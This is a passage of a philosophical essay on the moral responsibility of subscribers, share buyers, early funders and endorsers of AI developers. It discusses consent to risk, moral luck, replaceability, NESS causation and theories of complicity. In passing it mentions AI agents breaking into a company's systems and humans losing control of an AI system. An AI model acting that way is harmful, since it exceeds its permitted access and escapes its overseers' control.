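Consent would settle the matter more directly. A skydiver who accepts the danger has no complaint against the pilot. The subscriber can accept AI risk for herself, but she can't accept it for 8 billion others, and nobody has asked them. Requiring everyone's agreement would let any one person veto a new technology, so some philosophers ask instead what people could reasonably agree to. On the stipulated figures, the whole industry exposes each person to a 1 in 5,000 chance of death in a year when it takes in $200 billion. Americans accept a somewhat smaller annual chance of dying on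 the roads, about 1 in 8,500. A person could reasonably accept that danger to herself and still refuse the AI risk, because an AI catastrophe would kill everyone together and prevent any later generations, whom nobody can consult.

This emphasis on what each person could object to leads to a gentler verdict on the subscriber than expected effects do. Her effect on 8 billion people adds up to 0.0019 expected deaths, but she raises each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 4 trillion, which gives each of them a very weak complaint. Someone who thinks that moral complaints belong to individuals, and do not add up across people, will find little wrong with the subscription even on the most pessimistic line of the table. But the same reasoning would let a developer impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on everyone in the world for a modest benefit to each, although this would cause 8,000 expected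 deaths. Many people will see that as a reason to add up the complaints.

### Moral luck

Suppose two subscribers pay the same fee for the same reasons, but only one subscription helps trigger a catastrophe. Philosophers call this moral luck. Bernard Williams introduced the term in the 1970s, when he and Thomas Nagel debated whether factors outside a person's control can affect how much blame she deserves. In a standard example, two equally careless drivers take the same road, and a child runs out in front of only one of them. The drivers differ only in where the child happened to be, yet most people, like the courts, place more blame on the driver who kills the child.

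Those who reject this kind of luck hold that both drivers deserve the same blame, because they took the same risk. On this view, we can judge a subscriber today by what she knew and how much risk she added, and a later catastrophe would not make her more blameworthy. Those who accept moral luck think an important part of the judgment has to wait until we know whether a catastrophe happens. On their view, if none ever does, she is like the driver who got home safely, at fault for the risk at most.

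Michael Zimmerman's compromise is that the driver who kills the child is responsible for more things than the other driver, including a death, but is not more to blame. This seems the best view for indirect contributions. Someone whose payment led to a disaster would have more to regret, and more reason to help the survivors, than someone whose payment changed nothing. But it would be strange if she deserved much harsher blame when neither of them could ever find out whose payment had led to it.

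If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame, punish or compensate anyone, but that would not make the contributors blameless. A murderer whom the police never identify is still guilty, and someone who poisoned the last other person on Earth would have done wrong even with nobody left to accuse her. However, the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only about harms that would leave a court to hear the case.

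The accounts that find fault in the risk itself therefore matter more when the harm is extinction. Oberdiek holds that the wrong happens when someone takes a safe option away, and the victims are people alive today who can already object. Hansson's fair exchange and people's consent would both have to come in advance, since nobody could make up for an unfair share of the risk or give consent afterwards. Extinction is most difficult for a person who accepts moral luck, because the full blame would be deserved only when nobody was left to assign it. Most catastrophic misuse, by contrast, would leave survivors, such as the families of people killed by an engineered disease, who could ask who had paid for the system that helped to make the disease.

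## When someone else would have paid anyway

The buyer of $10,000 in Anthropic shares can say that someone else would have bought them if she had not, because many other investors were waiting to buy. People often use this defence, which Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) call the "replacement logic" in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They give two examples. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would happily take over the trade. Andrew Fastow, who helped to hide the losses of the energy company Enron, said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused. But Fastow added that this was no excuse, and compared it to defending a murder because someone else would have committed it.

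### Two claims that sound alike

"My money was not needed" and "someone else would have paid instead" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. Suppose a new AI developer needs $20 million to build a system, and only Ana, Ben and Chloe might fund it.

In one version of the story, all three give $10 million. The developer would have built the system without Ana's money, so the outcome is overdetermined, meaning there were more contributions than it needed. But nobody would have replaced Ana, so if she had refused, the developer would have had $10 million less.

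In the other version, Ana and Ben give $10 million each, and Chloe gives nothing because she would pay only if one of them refused. The system now needs every dollar, so Ana's contribution is pivotal given what the others did. But the developer would have had just as much money if Ana had refused, because Chloe would have paid instead.

| | All three give | Ana and Ben give, Chloe waits |
|---|---|---|
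| Did the system need Ana's money, given what the others gave? | No | Yes |
| Would someone have replaced it? | No | Yes |
| Developer's funds if Ana gives | $30 million | $20 million |
| Developer's funds if Ana refuses | $20 million | $20 million |

The sums in the table show why replaceability is usually the better defence. If Chloe would give the money in Ana's place, Ana's decision makes no difference to the developer's funds. If all three give, the developer doesn't need Ana's $10 million for this system but can still spend it on the next one.

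Subscribers can rarely claim that someone else would have paid in their place. A developer can sell as many chatbot subscriptions as its chips can serve, so cancelling one doesn't free a place for someone else unless chips are scarce. A subscriber can claim only that her $240 was not needed. In a share sale, however, the number of shares is limited, so the buyer takes shares that another investor wanted. An early funder of a laboratory with few other donors may be unable to claim either that she was replaceable or that her money was not needed.

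### The NESS test

The usual test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it, fails when the outcome is overdetermined. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines 10,000 strangers who each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, and any ten would have killed him. He would still have died if any one person hadn't thrown, so the test implies that none of the throwers caused his death, which is hard to believe.

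Legal theorists have a better test for such cases, known as NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened and were together enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the test from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement.

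Suppose a proposal needs three votes to pass, and Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan all vote for it. It would have passed without Ana's vote. But the votes of Ana, Ben and Chloe are together enough to pass it, and those of Ben and Chloe alone are not. Ana's vote is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other three.

The test works the same way for an oversubscribed share sale. Suppose Anthropic would build a certain data centre if it raised $60 billion from new shares. It raised $79.4 billion, so it could have built the data centre without any one small buyer's money. But our buyer's payment belongs to a set of payments that adds up to just $60 billion. That set is sufficient for the data centre and would fall short without her payment, so she is one of the data centre's causes.

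The people waiting in the queue do not change this result. An investor whose order the banks turned down paid nothing, so the set cannot include a payment from him. He would have paid if she had not, but only actual events count in the test. (His order did help to drive up the price, so it may be a cause of the extra money that Anthropic raised.) A person can therefore be a cause even if she is replaceable or the outcome is overdetermined.

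### Katz on purchases that make no difference

Katz uses this idea to argue that a purchase can contribute to wrongdoing without making any difference to it. In his main example, Carla sees a dress at Big Box, a national chain, and learns that child slaves made it. Big Box would stop stocking the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, but a million other customers do, so Carla's choice has no effect on what Big Box does. Katz argues that if she bought one, she would still be part of the cause, as each rock thrower is.

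He adds that her purchase could easily have mattered. If almost all the other customers had stopped buying, her purchase might have kept the dresses in the shop. A person who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind the shop gives Big Box no money and contributes nothing. The nearest equivalent with a chatbot is someone who reads an answer a friend has already printed out.

Denying that Carla contributes would have an odd consequence. A shopper could refuse to buy a slave-made dress from a small trader, who would notice the lost sale, yet buy the same dress from a large chain with a clear conscience. Likewise, it would be worse to pay a struggling AI company than one with 50 million subscribers, even if both were equally reckless.

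The example of the rock throwers supports Katz less than it seems to. A person who throws a rock at someone usually means to hurt him, and cannot be sure that enough of the other rocks will hit. Throwing the rock would be wrong even if it arrived a second after the man had died and so could not have helped cause his death. We can therefore condemn the throwers without deciding whether each of them helped cause the death. Carla and the subscriber do not mean to hurt anybody, and Katz accepts that what Carla does may be less wrong than throwing a rock.

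### Nefsky on helping

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, starts from the example of a Hillary Clinton supporter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, without supposing that it will decide the result. If someone points out that her vote will almost certainly make no difference, she is likely to say instead that she is expressing support or doing her duty. Nefsky thinks the supporter's first view of her vote was correct.

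In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky proposes that an act that could be part of what brings about an outcome can help if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Suppose many people each pour a pint of water into a tank for thirsty men in a desert. As long as the tank might end up with too little water, each pint helps, even though none of the men could detect the difference it makes. Once the tank is certain to be full, another pint is superfluous.

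This condition separates investors whom the NESS test treats alike. If a funding round may fall short, everyone who pays into it helps it succeed, even if their money turns out not to be needed. Once the banks hold orders for seven times the shares on offer, the sale is in no danger of failing for lack of buyers, so one more order does not help it happen. On Nefsky's account, the late buyer has at most helped to make the sale larger or raise the share price.

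### Trivial contributions and reasons to abstain

Critics of the NESS test say it counts too many things as causes. Katz considers a version of this objection in which three people vote for a proposal while a fourth kicks a rock. The votes and the kick together are enough to pass the proposal, so the kick might seem to be a cause too. He replies that only acts of a kind normally necessary or sufficient for such an outcome should count as causes.

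A simpler reply is that the kick was never a necessary element of the set, because the three votes are enough without it. Katz runs into trouble because he applies the test loosely. When four people vote and three votes are enough, he calls each vote a necessary part of the set of four, but the remaining three are still enough if any one is removed. Applied to the smaller sets used above, the test excludes the kick.

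Very small contributions are harder to rule out as causes. Someone who bought a single $83 share is as much a cause of Anthropic's data centre as a fund that bought a billion dollars' worth, because the test determines only whether someone is a cause. Measuring how much each person contributed requires other methods. Showing that someone is a cause therefore establishes very little about blame. Katz largely agrees. He points out that turning on a gas oven creates a tiny risk of killing other people, and it is not clear that this is wrong.

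The more serious difficulty is whether anyone has a reason to withhold a contribution that makes no difference. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account has implausible results in some cases, so we may never have a reason to help in her sense. He also argues that if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the one she identifies.

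The title of his paper is a good question. If the thirsty men will be equally well off whether or not I pour in my pint, it is hard to see what I achieve by pouring it. The account also needs a way to tell strong reasons from weak ones. A person with one free evening should surely give it to the campaign where it is more likely to matter, even if she would be helping either one. But if the strength of her reason depends on the expected effect, then the expected effect seems to explain most of why she should help. Nefsky's condition is more convincing as a guide to when a contribution has come too late to matter than as a separate source of obligation.

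Katz looks for reasons against buying that don't depend on the purchase's effects. A person who thinks slavery is monstrous and still buys a dress made by slaves acts against her own convictions, which damages her integrity. She also shows less regard for the slaves than she could have. Katz doesn't consider this disrespect a clear moral wrong and compares it to giving offence.

Reasons this weak settle what someone should do only when there is little reason to do otherwise. If Carla can buy an equally good dress made by well-treated workers at the same price, Katz thinks she should. If that dress costs three times as much, and she is a mother on a low income buying for her daughter's first day at school, buying the slave-made dress may be permissible. He is unsure whether it would be permissible if Carla were richer and paying more would only leave her less to spend on her own enjoyment.

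A subscriber who believes a rival developer is more careful, and could switch without losing anything, is in much the same position as Carla when she can buy the better dress for the same price. A translator who needs one particular system to earn a living is more like the mother. But the comparison makes the case against paying look stronger than it is, because everybody in Katz's example can see that slavery is wrong, while reasonable people disagree about whether developers are doing anything wrong. The reason of integrity therefore applies mainly to subscribers who already think developers are doing something wrong.

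### People who know they may not be pivotal

Falk and colleagues tested how people behave when their own choice may not matter. In their main experiment, 124 people, mostly students in Bonn, each chose whether to save a healthy young mouse and receive nothing, or have it killed and receive €10. They had watched a video of mice dying in gas, so they knew what killing involved. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight. Each member could take €10 or refuse it, and if anyone took the money, eight mice died.

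When people decided alone, 46.0 per cent chose the money and the killing. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, even though a decisive choice would have killed eight instead of one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04). People who thought their choice was less likely to be decisive were also more willing to take the money.

Every mouse in the group condition died, compared with 46 per cent when people decided alone, a contrast Falk and colleagues call "striking". Most of it comes from the rule that a group's mice died unless all eight members refused to kill. If group members had been exactly as willing to kill as people deciding alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7 per cent, so nearly every group would still have lost its mice. The change in behaviour is the rise of 12.6 percentage points in the share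 of people who chose to kill.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different choice, between €10 for oneself and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of participants deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations, 58.3 per cent kept it. When groups made the decision again, that share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed.

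In another version, group members chose one after another and could see earlier choices. Overall, 72.1 per cent took the money. In that version, 153 people chose after someone else had already destroyed the donation, which is the situation most like paying a developer that already has all it needs. Only eight of them gave up their €10.

*The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which investors behaved differently. The 832 participants bid real money for shares in invented companies. One kind of company gave part of its profit to charity, another took money from a charity fund and passed it to its shareholders, and a third did neither. After each bid, the computer drew a random price, and participants whose bid was higher bought the share at that price. They therefore had no reason to bid more or less than the share was worth to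 them.

For some participants, the charity gained or lost the same amount whether or not they bought the share. Someone who cared only about results would have ignored the charity in that condition. Yet participants bid 37 cents more for each extra dollar the charity received, and 46 cents less for each dollar it lost. This condition is the closest parallel to an investor who avoids AI shares while knowing that someone else will buy them.

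For other participants, the transfer happened only if they bought the share. Their bids rose by 55 cents per dollar. The gap between 37 and 55 cents was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and Bonnefon and colleagues report no evidence that investors seek to have an impact. But the published margins of error are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about minus 5 to plus 41 cents, so having an effect might matter to participants a lot or not at all. Among college graduates, the gap was slightly larger and closer to significance. The participants came from two websites that recruit for online studies, and many owned no shares, so professional investors might behave differently.

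The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Falk and colleagues found that having less chance of deciding the outcome made people more selfish, but more than 40 per cent of group members still refused the money. So did about 18 per cent of those who believed they had no chance of deciding the outcome. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people will pay to keep their distance from a harmful company, but the price was cents, not the €10 at stake in Falk's study. Many people apparently care about both what their choice changes and what it connects them with, but accept the connection more readily when avoiding it costs more.

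None of this settles what is right. Neither study included a question about whom participants would blame, and people can act on a reason they would reject on reflection, as Fastow did. A philosopher who judges acts by their effects could say that the group members who took the money reasoned well and the investors who paid extra for nothing made a mistake. A defender of Katz could say the opposite about both. The experiments do show that people are tempted to believe "it made no difference", which is a reason to check that claim carefully before relying on it.

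### When the excuse works

The laboratory that bred the mice in Falk and colleagues' experiment had found them unsuitable for research and would have gassed them all, but the researchers told participants this only afterwards. A student who took the €10 therefore left the mouse to the death it would have had anyway. Few people would say that this clears the student, who had believed the choice was between a dead mouse and a living one. Similarly, a funder who thought her grant was decisive cannot defend her decision by citing a rival offer she discovered years later, because she was willing to cause the harm she feared, even if she caused less.

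The excuse is much stronger when the contributor had good evidence in advance that someone would replace her in full. The buyer in Anthropic's sale largely had that evidence, because newspapers were reporting the demand. Her order still enlarged the sale by perhaps $470, and she is responsible for that effect and for whatever she knew about the company. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for the effects of a full $10,000.

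Often a replacement is only possible or partial, and then the excuse should count only in proportion:

expected addition = payment × (1 − chance of replacement × share replaced)

Suppose an early funder gives $30 million and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that others would have supplied two thirds of it. That possibility reduces her expected addition by $12 million (30 × 0.6 × 2/3), so she still adds $18 million in expectation.

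It also matters who the replacement would have been. Johnson claimed that other arms sellers would have fewer scruples than Britain, and Jaan Tallinn thinks that ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic in his place. If the replacement would have been worse, paying may do some good. But this defence requires the contributor to behave better than the replacement would have. A funder who takes a board seat to keep out a reckless investor, and then votes as that investor would have, has not prevented any harm. A funder also cannot say that the developer would have had the money anyway and then take credit for the safety research her money paid for, because that research would have been funded without her too.

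An excuse that works for one person may also fail for several people together. Because Chloe was waiting to pay, Ana and Ben can each say truthfully that refusing alone would have changed nothing. But if both had refused, Chloe's $10 million would not have been enough for the developer to build the system. If they could have agreed to refuse, each has to explain why they did not try.

The excuse fails when an act is wrong for some reason other than its effect on the developer's funds. Suppose the researcher tells a journalist that a company is the safest without having compared it with its rivals, and the journalist prints the claim. Another expert might well have said the same thing on as little evidence and misled readers just as much, but the researcher is still at fault for vouching for something she had not checked.

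## Complicity: knowledge, intention and the developer's own choices

A researcher who vouches for a company without checking does something wrong herself, whereas a complicit person shares responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Anyone who calls a subscriber an accomplice therefore has to say what the developer did wrong.

### What the developer does wrong

The most serious charge is reckless development, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with other people's lives. Whether a developer is reckless depends on the size of the risk, the benefits that might justify it and the precautions the developer could have taken. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk is more than 10 per cent will find almost any work on more powerful systems hard to defend, while someone who puts it at one in a million will not. Each company also has to be judged separately,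 because one developer may hold back a system for further tests while another releases a similar one untested.

A broken promise is easier to establish, because it doesn't depend on a forecast. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which reportedly never received it. "MisAnthropic" accuses Anthropic of retreating from its promise to pause. A company can have good reasons to change a policy, and announcing the change is more honest than quietly ignoring the policy. But supporters are harder to link to a broken promise. A subscriber's $20 helped OpenAI buy chips, but it did not lead the company to withhold them from its safety team.

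The third charge is that developers impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. This applies even to a careful developer, if its work adds to AI risk. The charge is most plausible if it allows Sven Ove Hansson's exception for fair systems of risk-taking that benefit the people exposed. People disagree about whether AI development qualifies for this exception, but someone can doubt that it does without believing that extinction is likely.

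Williams (2018) notes in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* that climate change seems to have many accomplices but no clear principal, meaning a person or group that commits the main wrong. AI fits the ordinary idea of complicity better, because a few companies decide which systems to train. Still, competition could make AI dangerous even if each company responded reasonably to what the others did. Williams would call people who take part in such a system complicit, because they lend it moral support regardless of how much difference they make. He doubts that blaming them is appropriate, since they have so few ways to avoid taking part. That reason for leniency is weaker for people who use chatbots, since most people can still do without them.

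If the developer does no wrong, its supporters are not complicit. Suppose a careful company, working under fair rules, has an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Its customers helped to pay for the system, but they did not contribute to a wrong. A customer who paid believing that the company was reckless could still be at fault for her own act, much like the student who took €10 believing that a healthy mouse would die.

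Sometimes the developer is an accomplice. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon, the terrorist commits the main wrong. The developer may be complicit because it released the chatbot without safeguards, and the subscriber is one step further removed. If humans lose control of an AI system, there may be no human attacker. The main wrong must then be the developer's decision to build or release the system, unless the system is itself a moral agent.

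### Taking part in a shared project

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person who intentionally takes part in a group's wrongdoing is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference her own part made. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that any one crew hardly affected the result. Peter Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains the view's appeal by saying that we would think badly of an airman who said he didn't care what had happened because he had no effect on the number killed. We expect regret and self-scrutiny from him that we don't expect from someone who spent the war at home in Iowa.

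As Katz sets them out, Kutz's conditions for a joint action are easy to meet. The members need roughly the same goal in mind, and each must act in order to contribute to it, but they needn't want it. An airman who opposed the bombing but flew to avoid a dishonourable discharge still took part in it.

An engineer who trains a developer's next system clearly takes part in its project. So does the early funder on the board, who helps decide what the developer does. The researcher takes part if she praises the developer in order to help it succeed, but not if she is giving a journalist her honest opinion. The buyer is a harder case because she owns a small piece of the company and wants it to make money, as its managers do, but she bought the shares for the return and would sell them if another company's shares looked better.

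The subscriber seems not to join any collective activity. Katz makes this objection about customers in general. Carla, who buys the slave-made dress, wants to wear it and is not trying to help the chain sell dresses. He considers two replies. David Schwartz argues that customers are part of the collective activity of making and selling a product, since the whole effort depends on them. Adrienne Martin argues that each buyer joins a group of consumers whose function is to signal demand. Katz answers that a shopper rarely shares the company's goal or has other shoppers in mind. This seems right about a person who pays for help with translations. Kutz's account better fits anyone who moved to Claude during the QuitGPT boycott to reward Anthropic, since they were paying partly to help a developer.

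Kutz's principle is also disputed. Atenasio (2018), in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, argues that the leading theories of this kind do not convincingly explain why taking part should make one person responsible for what the others do. John Gardner, in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that a person can participate in another's wrong only by making some difference to it. Even a full participant joins only a particular project. A board member who joined to build AI cautiously, and who votes against a reckless release, does not make that release her project merely by belonging to the organisation.

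### De Fine Licht on participation in generative AI

Critics of chatbots often argue that people who use them participate in a wrong, even if one user has no effect. De Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, examines whether this argument gives universities a reason to ban or heavily restrict students' use of generative AI. The wrongs he considers include environmental damage, threats to privacy and the exploitation of workers who screen disturbing material for as little as $1.50 an hour. An argument about catastrophe, which he does not discuss, would have the same structure.

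His first reply is that these wrongs depend on how particular companies behave. A developer could pay its workers properly and reduce its emissions, so using AI is not in itself participation in exploitation. The same reply applies to recklessness and broken promises, which one developer may be guilty of and another not, but it does not apply to the charge that building ever more capable systems imposes a risk without consent. If that is a wrong, every frontier developer commits it, and a customer who switches from one to another still participates in it.

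He also argues that the reasoning would rule out too much. Mining the materials for computers often involves exploitation and environmental damage. A university that had to avoid every product with such a history could hardly teach or do research, so he concludes that the principle must be flawed.

The objection succeeds against the claim that participation in a wrong is always decisive. It is weaker against the more modest claim that participation counts against an act, and counts more when the wrong is graver and easier to avoid. On that view, a university may keep the computers it cannot work without and still ask whether it needs a particular chatbot, and a subscriber may keep her phone but reconsider her subscription. In one respect, though, the case against computers and phones is stronger, because the harm to miners is happening now, while an AI catastrophe is a disputed possibility.

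### Knowingly contributing to a wrong

Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin put less weight on joining. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they hold that a person is complicit if she contributes to someone else's wrong from outside. A householder who gives money to a Scout troop contributes to its project without becoming a Scout. Likewise, someone who writes a cheque knowing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people with them is complicit in the killing, even if she only intended to hand over the money.

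Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity. The contribution must be voluntary, and the contributor must know, or be culpable for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that the act she contributes to is wrong. A person who meets these conditions has a case to answer, but she may be able to justify what she did, because contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do on balance. Mellema (2016) argues in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. That seems too harsh on an aid worker who can feed a starving village only by letting a warlord take some of the food.

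How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors. Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes them as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility requires voluntariness and the two kinds of knowledge. If any of these is missing, responsibility and blame are both zero. Badness means how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential the act was, how close it was to the wrong and whether the contributor could reverse it. Shared purpose means how far the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants.

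Suppose that the early funder and the subscriber are both fully responsible, share no wrongful purpose and support a developer whose recklessness has a badness of 100. If contribution were each person's share of the money, a funder who supplied a fifth of a laboratory's donations would score 20, and one of 50 million equal subscribers would score 0.000002. The units are arbitrary, but the funder's score is ten million times the subscriber's. The other parts of the contribution factor would lower the funder's score because the grant came years before the dangerous system and so is more remote, but raise it because the grant was harder to replace and impossible to take back.

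| | Takes part in a shared project (Kutz) | Extent of contribution (Lepora and Goodin) | Shares a wrongful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | No, unless she pays to help the developer | Tiny | Very unlikely |
| Buyer | Doubtful | Small | Unlikely |
| Early funder | Yes | Large | Depends on how she uses her seat |
| Researcher | Only if she means to advance the developer's plans | Depends on who acts on her praise | Unlikely |

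The two accounts lead to the same conclusion about the funder but different ones about the subscriber. For Kutz, she is outside the group and so is not complicit. For Lepora and Goodin, she is complicit if the developer acts wrongly and she could and should have known it, but she deserves almost no blame. Their account depends on a causal contribution, and her payment can count as one even if it changed nothing, as Katz argues. Lepora and Goodin's account fits these cases better, because it allows a $240 payment and a $30 million grant to be the same kind of act and still be judged very differently.

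On Lepora and Goodin's view, an accomplice can be more blameworthy than the person she helps, because the badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame for it. In an example they discuss, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Similarly, if a developer's staff deceived its managers about a dangerous system, the managers might have an excuse for releasing it that an investor who knew about the deception would lack.

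### Sharing the aim and merely assisting

Lepora and Goodin think sharing a wrongdoer's purpose is worse than assisting while disapproving of it. Almost nobody who supports a developer wants a catastrophe, and the developer doesn't want one either. If causing harm were the only wrongful purpose, the shared-purpose factor would be zero for every supporter.

But recklessness can involve a purpose too, such as beating a rival to a new system whatever the danger. We can test whether a supporter shares that purpose by asking how she would react if the developer became more careful without any loss to her. The buyer who wants a good return would be pleased, or at least indifferent. An investor who urges managers to skip safety tests because they slow the company down would be disappointed, since she wants the conduct that makes the developer reckless.

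As Reagle writes the formula, its second term, which covers shared purpose, includes neither the badness of the wrong nor the size of the contribution. Taken literally, the formula could add as much blame for wanting a friend to succeed in cheating in an exam as for wanting a murderer to succeed. It would make more sense to weight a shared purpose by how bad it is. An enthusiastic subscriber who thinks safety tests are a waste of time would then deserve criticism for her attitude, though her $20 would still have contributed very little.

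### The developer's choice in between

A developer's managers decide how to spend a supporter's money, so their decisions come between the money and any harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, held that we normally can't say a person caused a harm if someone else's free and informed act came in between. On that principle, the managers cause the harm, and the supporter at most gave them an opportunity.

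It doesn't follow that she is blameless. Gardner holds that accomplices make their difference through the principals they help, so the principal's free choice is a normal part of complicity. Katz gives the example of Bahani, who works at the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to Ryder, although Ryder's talk gives him good reason to expect a stabbing spree. Ryder freely chooses to stab people, but Bahani is still strongly complicit.

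The subscriber differs from Bahani mainly in how much she can predict. Lepora and Goodin give a contribution less weight for each choice or chance event between it and the wrong. That is reasonable when the choice could easily go either way, but a developer's choices are easy to predict once it has announced its plans. Anthropic said before its share sale that it would spend the proceeds on computing and staff, among other things, so anyone who bought shares could predict that it would build data centres. A donor to OpenAI in early 2017 had much less reason to expect a non-profit laboratory to set up a for-profit arm two years later.

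A supporter who estimates her expected effect should already have allowed for the chance that the developer's managers will spend her money harmlessly. She can't then reduce her blame again because they might have chosen well, since that would count the same choice twice. She can still say that the managers had more information and more control, and so have more to answer for.

Supporters who attach conditions to their money may still be complicit in the developer's other work. Katz imagines an agency that gives a government money earmarked for the arts, knowing that the government is carrying out ethnic cleansing. He thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because its gift lends the government legitimacy. A grant restricted to safety research can also lend a developer legitimacy, and it may free other money for training larger systems. A condition works better if it makes the developer do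 safety work it would not otherwise have done.

People tend to be lenient about harm done through others. Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested this in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009). Participants read about a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. In one version the company raised the price from $3 a pill to $9. In the other it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the direct increase more harshly, although it cost patients less. People who read both judged the sale more harshly.

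In a further experiment, Paharia and her colleagues found that a belief that the first company knew less or had less control did not fully explain the leniency. But when participants were able to reflect, indirectness mattered to them only to the extent that it suggested less knowledge or control. That seems the right standard for supporters. A subscriber deserves milder judgement than a manager because she knows less and controls almost nothing. A board member who leaves an unpopular decision to the chief executive, knowing what he will decide, should not be judged more mildly for doing so.

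### What supporters can foresee

A person is responsible for a harm only if she could reasonably have foreseen it. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine a machine that kills a stranger if someone happens to take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who unknowingly sets it off has caused a death but is not to blame. But a person who throws a rock at someone's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks use this standard to argue that those who build or deploy civilian AI share responsibility for its use in war, even if they never intended it.

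A subscriber can easily foresee that a developer will spend some of its income on more capable systems, since developers say so. She can't foresee which system might fail or how, but she can be responsible without knowing this, just as a drunk driver can be responsible without knowing whom he might hit. However, the less she can tell about whether her payment will do more harm than good, the less she can be held responsible for.

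A person is to blame for not knowing something if she could have found it out and should have tried. According to Lepora and Goodin, nobody ought to have known what she had no way of learning. How much effort she should make depends on how much she is contributing. Half an hour's reading seems enough before a $20 payment, but a funder about to give $30 million should spend weeks questioning staff and critics. A board member is to blame for not knowing about safety tests if she avoids asking because she fears the answer. The buyer in Anthropic's offering had less to look for, because the warning was in the prospectus she was given.

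Deception shifts blame from the buyer to the seller. Katz describes a website called FairClothing that claims to sell dresses made by well-treated workers but secretly buys them from the chain that uses slaves. Carla isn't complicit when she shops there in good faith. She becomes complicit only if she learns the truth and keeps shopping there. Likewise, a developer that lies about its safety tests takes over responsibility from the customers who believed it. Its endorsers have a weaker excuse if they claimed to have checked its safety.

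### Reasonable disagreement as an excuse

All four contributors know that serious researchers disagree about AI risk. Suppose one of them carefully reads both sides and concludes that the danger is tiny and the developer is doing nothing wrong. If she is mistaken, she has contributed to a wrong, but her ignorance is not culpable, so on Lepora and Goodin's account she is not to blame. That excuses her but doesn't show that the payment was right.

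The excuse covers fewer people than it seems to. Most readers of the debate end up unsure, and someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer is acting recklessly can't behave as if the chance were zero. Similarly, a hunter who is 70 per cent sure that the shape in the bushes is a deer should not shoot. Much less is at stake in one subscription, but the same reasoning applies, so a subscriber's doubt should weaken the case against paying but not remove it.

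If the buyer privately agrees with Hubinger and buys the shares anyway, she can't excuse herself by citing Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think he is wrong, because their doubts played no part in her decision. Disagreement about extinction also doesn't excuse supporting a developer that is careless about biological weapons, a danger that many sceptics acknowledge.

The excuse can also stop applying. A conclusion that was reasonable in 2023 may not be reasonable after AI agents have broken into a company's systems, and someone who renews her subscription every month has repeated chances to reconsider. New evidence could also give a worried supporter good reason to be less concerned.

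### Legal thresholds

Courts demand more than most moral philosophers do before they treat help as complicity. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, whose services the group had used to recruit and raise money. They sued under an American statute that makes a person liable for knowingly providing substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the companies knew the group was using their platforms, but found that they had treated it like their billions of other users and had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack.

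The court contrasted them with Linda Hamilton, the defendant in an earlier case. For years she kept the accounts for her partner, who made his living from burglary. Her partner killed a man during one break-in, and she was liable for the death although she was not there and did not know of it in advance. The court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a great deal of one can make up for less of the other.

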